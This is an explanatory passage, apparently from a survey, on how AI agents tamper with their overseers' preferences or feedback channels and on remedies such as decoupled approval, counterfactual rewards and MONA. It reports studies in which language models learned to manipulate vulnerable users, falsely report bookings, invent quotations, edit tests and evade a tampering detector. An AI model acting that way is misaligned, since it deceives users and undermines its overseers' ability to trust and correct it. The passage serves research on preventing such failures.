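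Carroll and colleagues try to avoid the question with a rule that accepts a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. The rule could severely limit a tutor or a therapy chatbot, because much of its purpose is to change people. So the designer has to decide which ways of changing the overseer are acceptable before any arrow in the diagram can count as tampering.

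### Training on users' approval

The best-known experiments on this failure date from 2024 and used models that are now far behind the frontier. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and an update made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Four settings supplied about 128,000 opening situations:

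- **Therapy:** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Politics:** Users approved of agreement. The model learned to agree with even the most extreme views.
- **Booking:** The booking tool failed, and users, who could not see this, disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to report a successful booking or to talk users out of the trip.
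- **Advice:** Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, and if they did it they had a good experience and gave better ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

The starting model had been safety-trained and behaved well in nearly all cases, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

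Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background notes and encouraged only them, while giving the others sound advice. The notes contained hints that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them without those hints.

The model tampers with the overseer only when it talks users out of a trip they wanted, or coaxes hesitant users into an act that leaves them in a better mood when they rate the model. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. The therapy and politics users approved of encouragement and agreement from the start, so the model was gaming a standard they already held. Reporting a booking that never happened falsifies the record, so that failure is in the sensor.

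Their attempts to fix the problem show how one failure can replace another. They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter had prevented tampering with the sensor but not with the overseer. In the therapy setting, mixing in ordinary safety data reduced the harm only a little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, although the resulting models scored better on safety benchmarks.

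Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no change, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training. Checking such a system therefore requires looking at its conversations with the kind of user it was trained on.

The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so a short planning horizon does not prevent this failure. Carroll and colleagues explain why shortening the horizon can help or hurt. Converting Bob brings more reward only from the third step, so a shorter horizon removes that incentive. Clickbait brings reward immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a system will choose it if it looks only one step ahead, but not if it looks further.

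This training involved no real people. Williams and colleagues reply that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users would give such ratings. They also cited a supporting study with real evaluators, but that study has since come into question.

### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether ordinary training makes a model's mistakes harder to see. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually with a reward model as the judge. In one task, models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, and in the other they wrote programs. Thirty-five evaluators judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 computing students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether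 an output came from before or after training.

Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their output more often. The table gives the share of all verdicts that were wrong and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
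|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Inventing a quotation falsifies the record, while the other tactics mostly exploit weaknesses that hurried readers already have. Wen and colleagues did not test whether the evaluators' standards changed afterwards, so the study is better evidence for gaming and false records than for tampering with the overseer.

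In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training setup was also badly flawed. The code cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right, which trained the model to be persuasive rather than correct.

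Chandna and colleagues repaired the setup for the general reward model and switched to Llama 3.1, which can read a whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on details that had little to do with human feedback.

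They retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. People did accept more wrong outputs from Wen and colleagues' trained models, but the study no longer shows that a well-built training process has this effect. Its most useful lesson now is that training for approval is most likely to teach persuasion when neither the agent nor the judge can find out what is true.

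### Records from deployed assistants

In *Position* (2026), Chandna and colleagues argue for optimising language models for users' well-being. They acknowledge that optimising for users' approval has gone wrong in deployed products, and cite OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that the problem is not an edge case.

The largest body of evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who ran automated classifiers on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found that fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential to disempower them.

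Some of these users had visibly adopted false beliefs during the conversation, and they also gave more thumbs-up than average. The full path appears here in real use, with the assistant's replies followed by a change in the user and then a better rating. But people who had sent messages the assistant wrote for them and later regretted it rated those conversations well below average. Overseers can penalize an influence they notice, but people who hold a false belief don't realize it is false. The data are observational, so they can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

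Whether training reinforces such behaviour depends on how user feedback is processed before it updates the model. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and let a standard preference model pick the best. Stronger selection did not change the share of disempowering replies much. Selecting on raw thumbs-up ratings would probably have raised it. A preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness therefore seems to remove most of the incentive to manipulate users, but it adds no incentive to avoid manipulation.

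In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models to find when models learn to give in to users. Models that had only learned to predict text largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every checkpoint after that stage showed this behaviour. This points to later training as the source, though later training includes imitation of example answers as well as optimisation for people's preferences. A model that gives in has also learned what overseers like without changing its overseer.

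### Freezing the overseer's standard

To remove the incentive, a designer has to make the agent's objective depend on a version of the overseer's standard that the agent cannot change. The simplest is a snapshot. The designer collects judgements before the agent can influence anyone, fits a preference model to them, freezes it, and uses it to score all the agent's later behaviour. In the diamond example, this holds generosity at 1 in the calculation, so flattery earns 1 × 2 = 2 and work earns 4. Taping the lens still earns 6, because the frozen model scores whatever the camera records.

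A frozen preference model also gives the agent no reason to ask the overseer for information, since the answers can't change its score. But the model keeps every error in people's original ratings and doesn't reflect any later change of mind. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, at a time when he approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot will keep encouraging those habits even if Charlie would have come to question them.

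Even when the standard is frozen, the agent can still change the person's preferences. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If he became one, he would hate it and score each further step at −10. Because the Derek who gave the ratings wanted to be a poet, an agent that maximises the snapshot pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, changing his preferences as a side effect.

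Designers can update the snapshot from time to time, but if the new judgements come from people the agent has already influenced, the agent can again increase its reward by changing how people judge. For example, Bob the conspiracy theorist would ask for more conspiracy content.

### Learning that an agent can steer

If the agent is to keep learning what people want, the designer has to know whether it can steer the result. Armstrong and colleagues' distinction between riggable and uninfluenceable learning was made for this. Let e(h) be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how likely the learning process makes each of them after the history h. The process is unriggable if the sum

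Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π, where ξ again stands for the agent's prior beliefs. The same must hold from any point partway through. Otherwise the process is riggable. Uninfluenceable learning is stricter, since it lets the reward function depend only on facts that the agent cannot alter.

Riggable learning can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose a child knows that its mother will answer "banker", worth 10, and its father "doctor", worth 1, and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Yet asking the father would have been better by either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that learns by an unriggable process and plans optimally never makes such a choice.

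They also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour, if the designer may enlarge the set of possible environments. So an uninfluenceable process protects the overseer only if the agent learns from the right facts. In the next two remedies, the designer chooses those facts differently.

### Inferring what the overseer wants

Direct learning treats the overseer's wishes as a hidden fact. The agent starts with a probability for each setting Θ⋆ of the intended reward function. The designer also supplies a likelihood, the probability of each thing the overseer might say or do if a given Θ⋆ were true. After each piece of evidence, the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected intended reward.

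No arrow runs from the agent's actions to Θ⋆, so the agent cannot raise its score by changing the overseer's wishes. Evidence from the overseer affects the score only through the agent's later decisions. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the only incentive the agent can have to influence this evidence is to make it more informative. They assume that the evidence has no other effect on the world, does not enter the reward directly and carries information only about the intended reward. In their grid world, the agent can visit a user who corrects its reward function, and a direct learner that trusts the user does so as soon as it can.

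Much then depends on the likelihood, and here a wrong model of how people err does damage. Suppose that an agent gives even odds to the overseer's wanting diamonds or rocks, and that its likelihood has people approving of a plan 90% of the time if they want it and 10% of the time if they don't. The agent flatters the overseer, proposes diamonds, and gets approval. Its probability for diamonds rises to

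(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

But if a flattered overseer approves of any plan 90% of the time, the approval carried no information and the probability should have stayed at 0.5. The agent had no incentive to flatter, because by its own model approval was equally likely either way, but it is still badly misled. More data will not correct the likelihood, because nobody observes Θ⋆ directly. Everitt and colleagues point out that evidence the agent has tampered with does not fit an assumption designers often make, that people choose better options more often than worse ones.

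The incentive to gather information can also lead the agent to coerce the overseer. Suppose delivering the right thing is worth 10 and delivering the wrong thing 0. At even odds the agent expects 5, and a certain answer would raise this to 10, so the answer is worth 5 to it. Unless the objective also counts the overseer's distress, the agent gains the same 5 whether it asks politely or interrogates the overseer forcefully. A likelihood that marks forced answers as unreliable would weaken the incentive to use force, but only for the kinds of pressure the designer foresaw.

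The agent also mishandles genuine changes of mind, because Θ⋆ never changes. If the overseer has approved of diamonds ten times and now asks for rocks, applying the likelihood above to each statement separately gives odds of 9⁹, or about 387 million, to one in favour of diamonds, so the agent will treat the new request as a slip. A designer can let the hidden wishes change over time, but must then specify which changes are genuine, which the diagram does not show.

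### Asking what the overseer would have said

The counterfactual reward function replaces the overseer's hidden wishes with a prediction. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward function that someone will write and put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write its own and put that in the envelope. If the instruction instead refers to what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still put a note in the envelope, but the note doesn't change what would have been there.

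To build such an agent, the designer first chooses a safe policy that has little effect on the overseer. The agent learns from experience how the overseer's judgement responds to events. It predicts the reward function the overseer would have settled on if the agent had followed the safe policy, and pursues that reward function in the actual world.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid. Money one step north of the agent is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope one step south is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An ordinary agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and until it asks, it gives each career a weight of one half. The counterfactual agent pursues the career the mother would name, because the safe policy goes to her. The table shows the average reward under the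 best policy each agent could learn.

| What the parents will say | Ordinary agent, by its own reckoning | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walks to the mother for an answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids asking and takes the money, because an answer would commit it to the poorer career. In the last, it asks the father because he is closer, and he disagrees with the mother half the time. That process is unriggable, since each parent is equally likely to give either answer, but the agent can still influence which answer it gets.

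These results show that the method removes the incentive, but not that it finds the right goal. The mother's answer counts as correct only because the safe policy leads to her. If the safe policy led to the father, his answer would count as correct instead.

Unlike direct learning, the counterfactual method needs no theory of how people's statements reflect their wishes. The agent can learn how the overseer responds, provided the overseer responds the same way in the actual and imagined worlds. However, the method does not correct mistakes the overseer would have made under the safe policy. The agent also still has an incentive to gather information, in this case about what the overseer would have said.

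The method also ignores real changes of mind if they would not have happened under the safe policy, so it blocks teaching as well as flattery. Suppose the agent's honest report alerts an overseer to a danger, and the overseer then wants the work done differently. Under the safe policy, the overseer would not have received the report or changed their mind, so the agent carries on as before.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that, with either remedy, a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. A designer who wants uninfluenceable learning therefore has to settle a great deal in advance.

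### A baseline for a person

On the grid, the safe policy was three steps east. The safe policy is much less clear when someone has used an assistant every day for three years. Without the assistant, they might have a different job, different friends and different opinions, and nobody can check a prediction of what they would then want. A baseline that starts this morning is easier to predict, but everything the assistant did to the person before today becomes part of the baseline.

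Carroll and colleagues examine a related objective, which scores events by the preferences a person would have developed if the agent had done nothing. Unlike a snapshot, it allows for natural changes of mind, but it excludes any improvement the agent could have brought about. It also fails Derek as the snapshot does, because he would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the agent still pushes him into a life he will hate. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives, and each either rewards some unwanted influence or is so cautious that in many cases the agent does best by doing nothing. Path-specific objectives, which leave out the effects that pass through the overseer, also need a baseline.

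For a population, a designer can measure a baseline instead of imagining one, by having people who have never used the agent rate samples of its work. Their ratings can also train or refresh the preference model. These raters are harder to target because, as Williams and colleagues note, a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who will judge it. It can learn only tricks that work on the average annotator, whereas a user's own messages reveal what will work on that user. The raters will lack any true information the agent gave its users, and they cannot say what a particular user would have wanted without the agent. But if users rate the same work much more generously than these raters do, the designer knows that something has changed the users' standards, and can then find out whether it informed them, as a price list would, or swayed them, as flattery would.

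## When the agent corrupts the link that carries feedback

Freezing the overseer's standard does not help if the agent can forge the message that carries the rating, as in the diamond example. Training then reinforces forging, because the update uses the rating that arrives.

Designers usually respond by securing the channel against tampering. If they aren't sure it is secure, they can also look for a training method under which corrupted feedback doesn't favour the action that corrupted it. Whether such a method exists depends on what kinds of corruption are possible.

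### A model of corrupted feedback

The textbook model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each action in each state. It has no channel, so the reward always arrives intact. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, add a channel and call the result a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. At each step t, the agent takes an action Aₜ and also sends the overseer a query Kₜ, for example about how good some action would be. The reply has two stages:

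true feedback: Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ)

observed feedback: D̃ₜ₊₁ = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁)

The feedback function δ gives the overseer's answer, and the corruption function c turns that answer into what the agent receives. The corruption function depends on the state after the agent has acted, so an action can change the answer the agent receives to a question about that action. When the agent in the diamond example forges the message, the true feedback is 2, the corruption function adds 5, and the observed feedback is 7.

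In ordinary reinforcement learning, the query is always the action the agent has just taken. The model lets a designer choose other queries, such as a request for a demonstration or a question about an action the agent did not take. The designer cannot choose the corruption function, which is part of the environment. A separate true reward measures how well the agent does the task, but the agent never receives it.

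Kumar and colleagues assume that the true feedback is accurate, which excludes gaming. In their equations, the overseer judges the actual state, so the sensor cannot fail. However, they apply the model to a personal assistant that changes its user's preferences. They count as corruption any difference between what the user says and what the user would ideally have said before any manipulation. A remedy for tampering with the channel could therefore also work for tampering with the overseer, if the change in the overseer meets the remedy's conditions.

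### Why learning needs a limit on corruption

If any corruption function is possible, no learning method is reliable. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* by constructing pairs of worlds that an agent cannot tell apart, however much experience it has.

One of their examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 per step in the shower and 0.6 per step when it bakes cakes. These may be the true rewards, or the true rewards may be 0 and 0.4, with a fault that turns every reward x into 1 − x. The robot observes the same numbers either way, so it has to act the same way in both worlds. The table shows its true reward over ten steps.

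| Steps in the shower / baking | If the rewards are accurate | If the fault inverts them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 / 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 0 / 10 | 6 | 4 |

The best possible totals are 10 in the accurate world and 4 in the inverted one. A robot that always showers falls 4 short in the inverted world, and one that always bakes falls 4 short in the accurate world. A robot that divides its time equally falls 2 short in both, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case shortfall.

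The general proof uses the same trick. Any world with rewards between 0 and 1 has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. Let M and m be the highest and lowest true totals that any policy can get over t steps in the original world, and let G be the agent's total. In the mirror world, the best total is t − m and the agent gets t − G. The agent's shortfalls in the two worlds are M − G and G − m, which add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Choosing the original world to be the one where M − m is largest shows that every agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

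Everitt and colleagues show that even when the number of corrupt states is limited, an agent that treats rewards only as evidence about the true reward can still settle in a corrupt state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. The robot gets all its information about the shower's reward while in the shower, so it never receives evidence that the reward is corrupt.

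Everitt and colleagues therefore propose decoupled reinforcement learning, in which an agent in one state can learn the reward of another. If at most q states are corrupt and the robot can learn the shower's reward from more than 2q states, the correct readings outnumber the false ones, so the robot can find the true reward by majority vote. With at most one corrupt state, three readings are enough. A single reading is enough if it comes from a state the designer knows is safe, such as the laboratory where the robot was built.

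Learning is also possible if the learner knows an upper limit on the total number of flipped labels. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) makes this assumption about an adversary that sees each correct label and may flip it. The assumption is reasonable for a few malicious raters, but it offers little protection against an agent that has taken over the link, because such an agent could flip every label.

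Extra information also helps only if the learner uses it properly. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, gave language models a log of reported payouts from a two-option game, in which the reporter might have started inverting every result. The prompt included one independently verified result, which was enough to determine whether the reporter was honest. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, identified every dishonest reporter, but called an honest reporter a liar 38% of the time when nothing in the game had changed. The model had to answer with a single letter, without first reasoning in writing, so a current model that reasons might do much better.

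### Asking about an action the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) decouple actions instead of states. Their overseer gives approval, a number δ(s, k) for how much the overseer would like the agent to take action k in state s, taking long-term consequences into account. Training can then maximise each action's approval separately, without adding up later scores.

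If an agent proposed every action to a person and waited for a rating before acting, no action could corrupt its own rating, but the person would have to keep up with the agent in real time. Decoupled approval achieves a similar effect without the wait. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It takes one, a, and asks for approval of the other, k. Training then makes k more or less likely, depending on the answer.

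The action the agent takes can still corrupt the answer. But because the agent chose the question independently of that action, the answer to a question about tampering is no more likely to be corrupted than the answer to one about honest work.

Uesato and colleagues prove that this works if the corruption adds the same amount to every answer. Let b(s′) be the amount added in the state s′ that follows the action, so that the observed feedback is δ(s, k) + b(s′). A policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters θ by a small step in the direction

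(observed feedback) × ∇ log π(k | s),

where π(k | s) is the probability that the policy chooses k in state s, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the change in θ that makes k more likely. The expected direction is

E[ (δ(s, k) + b(s′)) · ∇ log π(k | s) ] = E[ δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s) ] + E[ b(s′) ] · E[ ∇ log π(k | s) ].

The last term splits into two factors because s′ depends on a, which the agent drew independently of k. The second factor is zero, since

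E[ ∇ log π(k | s) ] = Σ_k π(k | s) · ∇ log π(k | s) = ∇ Σ_k π(k | s) = ∇ 1 = 0.

This leaves the same expected update as uncorrupted approval would give. In ordinary training, a and k are the same action, so the term does not split and the corruption does not cancel.

The proof holds for b of any size, even if the overseer doesn't recognise tampering. But the overseer's approval must be accurate, including for actions that the agent never took and whose results the overseer never saw.

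### A worked example

Suppose that an agent can either work or tamper. The overseer's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. The policy currently tampers half the time. Under decoupled approval, four combinations are equally likely:

| Action taken | Question about | True approval | Observed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
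| Work | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 1 | 11 |
| Tamper | Tampering | 0 | 10 |

Questions about work receive (1 + 11) / 2 = 6 on average, and questions about tampering receive (0 + 10) / 2 = 5. Work is ahead by 1, as it is in the true approval. Ordinary training uses only the rows where the action and the question match, so it compares 1 for work with 10 for tampering.

The expected update makes tampering more likely in ordinary training and less likely in decoupled training. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of tampering, and p is the probability of tampering, the expected update is p(1 − p) times the difference between the feedback for tampering and the feedback for work. With p = 0.5, this is 0.25 × (10 − 1) = +2.25 in ordinary training and 0.25 × (5 − 6) = −0.25 in decoupled training.

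These are averages, and individual updates vary widely. When the agent both tampers and asks about tampering, the feedback of 10 pushes it strongly towards tampering, and only updates from the other combinations reverse this on average. A bonus of 1,000 would leave the average update unchanged but make each update far noisier, so the agent might need many more samples to detect the difference of 1.

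### Corruption that depends on the question

The proof holds only if the corruption does not depend on the question. The next table covers other kinds of corruption in the same example, for a policy that tampers with probability p.

| Effect of tampering | Average feedback for work | Average feedback for tampering | Work stays ahead if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to every answer | 1 + 10p | 10p | Always |
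| Multiplies every answer by 2.5 | 1 + 1.5p | 0 | Always |
| Replaces every answer with 10 | 1 + 9p | 10p | p is below 1 |
| Swaps the two ratings | 1 − p | p | p is below 0.5 |
| Adds 10 only to answers about tampering | 1 | 10p | p is below 0.1 |

Flattery that raises all of an overseer's ratings by the same factor has the same effect as multiplying every answer, so decoupled approval can handle it too.

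The last row is the dangerous one. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise only their own ratings self-aggrandizing. A question about tampering receives 10p on average, and a question about work receives 1. When p is above 0.1, the expected update therefore makes tampering more likely. At p = 0.5, for example, the tampering question receives 5 on average. When p is below 0.1, the expected update makes tampering less likely, so the outcome depends on how often the agent tampers at the start.

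Uesato and colleagues suspect that some form of their guarantee holds when such actions are rare enough, but they do not prove it. In this example, the threshold is the difference in true approval divided by the bonus. If a more capable agent could add 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to p = 0.001. Decoupling is robust to an agent getting better at inflating all its feedback, but not to an agent getting better at inflating the feedback for one action.

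Decoupling gives no protection if asking about an action is enough to corrupt the feedback. An answer that instructs the grading model to award full marks can corrupt it this way, because the training procedure has to show the grader the answer to ask about it. The bonus then arrives every time, whatever action the agent takes, so the average feedback is 10 for tampering and 1 for work at any value of p. The method works only where asking about an action is safer than taking it, as when an overseer rates a proposed command that nobody has run.

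### A tampering incentive that a diagram can miss

Drawing the action and the question independently can still fail if the learning method mixes data from different stages of training. Uesato and colleagues found this with Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of each action's approval and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. They simulated the example above, with approvals of 1 and 0 and a bonus of 10.

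The agent usually takes the action its estimates favour and usually asks about that same action. Answers carry the bonus only when the agent tampers, so over training the bonus falls mainly on questions about tampering, even though the action and the question are independent at each step. The estimate for tampering therefore stayed above the estimate for work on almost every step.

The remedy is to make each update larger in proportion to how unlikely the question was. Uesato and colleagues ran each version 100 times from random starting estimates. With the correction, the estimates favoured work on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs. This happened in 15 runs without the correction and in none with ordinary approval training. The policy-gradient version, which doesn't need the correction, met the same standard in 95 runs.

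A causal influence diagram of a single step would not reveal this problem, because no arrow runs from the question to the corruption in either version. Both versions also use the same feedback function, so a designer has to examine the learning algorithm as well as the objective it is supposed to maximise.

### The Unlock Door experiment

To test these methods on agents with neural networks, Uesato and colleagues used REALab, a simulated 3D world built by Kumar and colleagues. REALab has no protected reward signal. Feedback has to pass through registers, which are physical objects in the world that the agent can move. The main kind is a pair of blocks whose distance along one axis encodes a number. Moving one block corrupts the current reading, while moving the other also corrupts all later ones.

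In the Unlock Door task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Standing on a sensor opens the door. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best course is to collect the small ones first.

The approval came from an overseer network that had learned the task from secure rewards. This network did not penalize tampering, so any reduction in tampering had to come from the training method. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

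| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard training with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
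| Standard training on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving the registers, so its 6% tampering rate was probably accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients reduced tampering to the same level, with a slightly lower return.

Decoupling accounted for only part of the improvement. Tampering had already fallen from 78% to 18% in the policy-gradient agent trained on approval without decoupling. That agent did not seek out registers, because a chance to tamper later earned it nothing now. It collected apples, moved a register when its route passed one, and went back to collecting apples. Decoupling removed most of this opportunistic tampering.

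In a second task, Seek-Avoid, every approval-trained agent tampered in at most 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, while agents given standard training tampered in 68%. The simulated overseer in this task had learned to avoid tampering, which may explain why decoupling made no difference. Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. Decoupled approval reached at least 80% of the overseer's own return in all of them, and ordinary approval did so in 35%.

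The experiment is good evidence that decoupling works in the conditions it was designed for, but weaker evidence that it works in harder ones. The two-block registers cannot permanently raise the feedback for one particular action, so the experiment did not test the most troublesome kind of self-aggrandizing action. Kumar and colleagues also report that agents could solve the tasks without noticing the registers, and that they had to adjust the registers' distance. An assistant that must talk to its overseer to do its job has far more opportunities to influence the feedback.

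### Why the tampering detector failed

The detector in the table was a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering and normal behaviour. It caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent that had not contributed to those examples. Uesato and colleagues then used the detector in training. The agent lost reward in proportion to the estimated probability that it was tampering, and the episode ended if that probability passed 0.5.

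The agent learned to tamper in a way the detector missed, and did so in 46% of episodes without triggering an early end. The detector's accuracy had been measured on agents that had no reason to avoid it. Once the reward included a penalty for detected tampering, undetected tampering earned more reward than detected tampering or honest work, so training favoured any tampering the detector missed.

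The same detector did reduce tampering, from 6% to 2%, when the rewards were secure. The agent gained nothing by moving the registers, so it had no reason to get around the detector, and the penalty only discouraged accidents. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend combining detection with a training method that doesn't reward tampering. The difference between 78% and 84% does not show that the detector increased tampering, since the rate for standard training varied by about 20 points between runs.

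### What became of decoupled feedback

Later researchers have mostly adopted the idea behind decoupled approval, and the 2020 algorithms seem to have had little direct use. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes these algorithms as a particularly pure form of process-based feedback, in which overseers rate individual steps instead of final results. If an assistant's action changes what its user later approves of, that later approval does not count towards the action's score. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues also connected decoupled approval to path-specific objectives by treating the mechanism that generates reward as a variable the agent should have no incentive to influence.

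*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the closest well-known successor, keeps the approval and the short horizon but drops the independent question. An overseer predicts how useful each action will be, and training maximises only the immediate score. The approval must not depend on what the action led to. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. MONA did not, because the model no longer earned credit for making the next step easier.

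MONA removes the incentive to prepare future tampering, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still gain by taking an action that corrupts the approval for that same action. The approval-trained agents in Unlock Door had this weakness when they passed a register. Decoupling can reduce it if asking about an action does not trigger the same corruption as taking it.

Both methods depend on good approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced MONA's perfect overseer with a learned one in a small test of sensor tampering. The best agent never tampered, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained it for at most a few thousand steps, while the original experiment used about a million, so the gap may mostly reflect too little training.

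*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* uses "decoupled" in another sense, to mean that a model still grades its own work but the grade no longer sets its reward. The experiment trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B's grade for its own summaries became its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under an external reward. The self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so decoupling removed the incentive to inflate grades but left considerable overconfidence.

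Developers of coding agents have focused on protecting the channel. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training these agents, recorded edits to test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases before its developers added defences. It now withholds the tests until grading and reverts any changes to them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark, rebuilds the agent's program from its source code and runs it under an account that cannot write to the reward file. It also gives zero reward if any test fails to run, which removes the incentive to block tests.

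Guarding the link can remove the benefit of tampering without stopping it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that after its developers had closed known leaks, agents tampered with the tests in 3.69% of runs and with the evaluation software in 8.25%. These runs passed the final check 47.29% and 41.47% of the time, respectively, compared with 59.99% for all runs. Agents may have tampered mainly on tasks they were already failing, so the lower pass rates do not prove that tampering hurt their scores. The developers also added a monitor that reviews the agent's behaviour during training. Penalising the behaviour it flags could teach agents to evade the monitor, as happened with the detector in Unlock Door.

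Decoupled approval would be hard to use in place of these guards, because it relies on getting feedback about an action without having to take it. A test suite can judge a program only by running it, and a program that tampers with the tests does so when it runs. The grader therefore still has to run the program somewhere the program cannot access the result.

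## When the agent blocks corrections or stop commands

An agent can also gain by blocking a message. In the diamond example, the agent gained from the forged rating itself. Blocking a correction brings no new rating, but it lets the agent keep pursuing its old objective after the overseer has decided to change it. Blocking a stop command lets the agent keep working. Decoupled approval does not help here, because it cancels errors in the feedback the agent receives but cannot supply missing feedback.

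Corrections and stop commands affect the agent's score by changing what the agent does later, so whether it has an incentive to block them depends on how it predicts its own later actions.

### A reward function that starts out wrong

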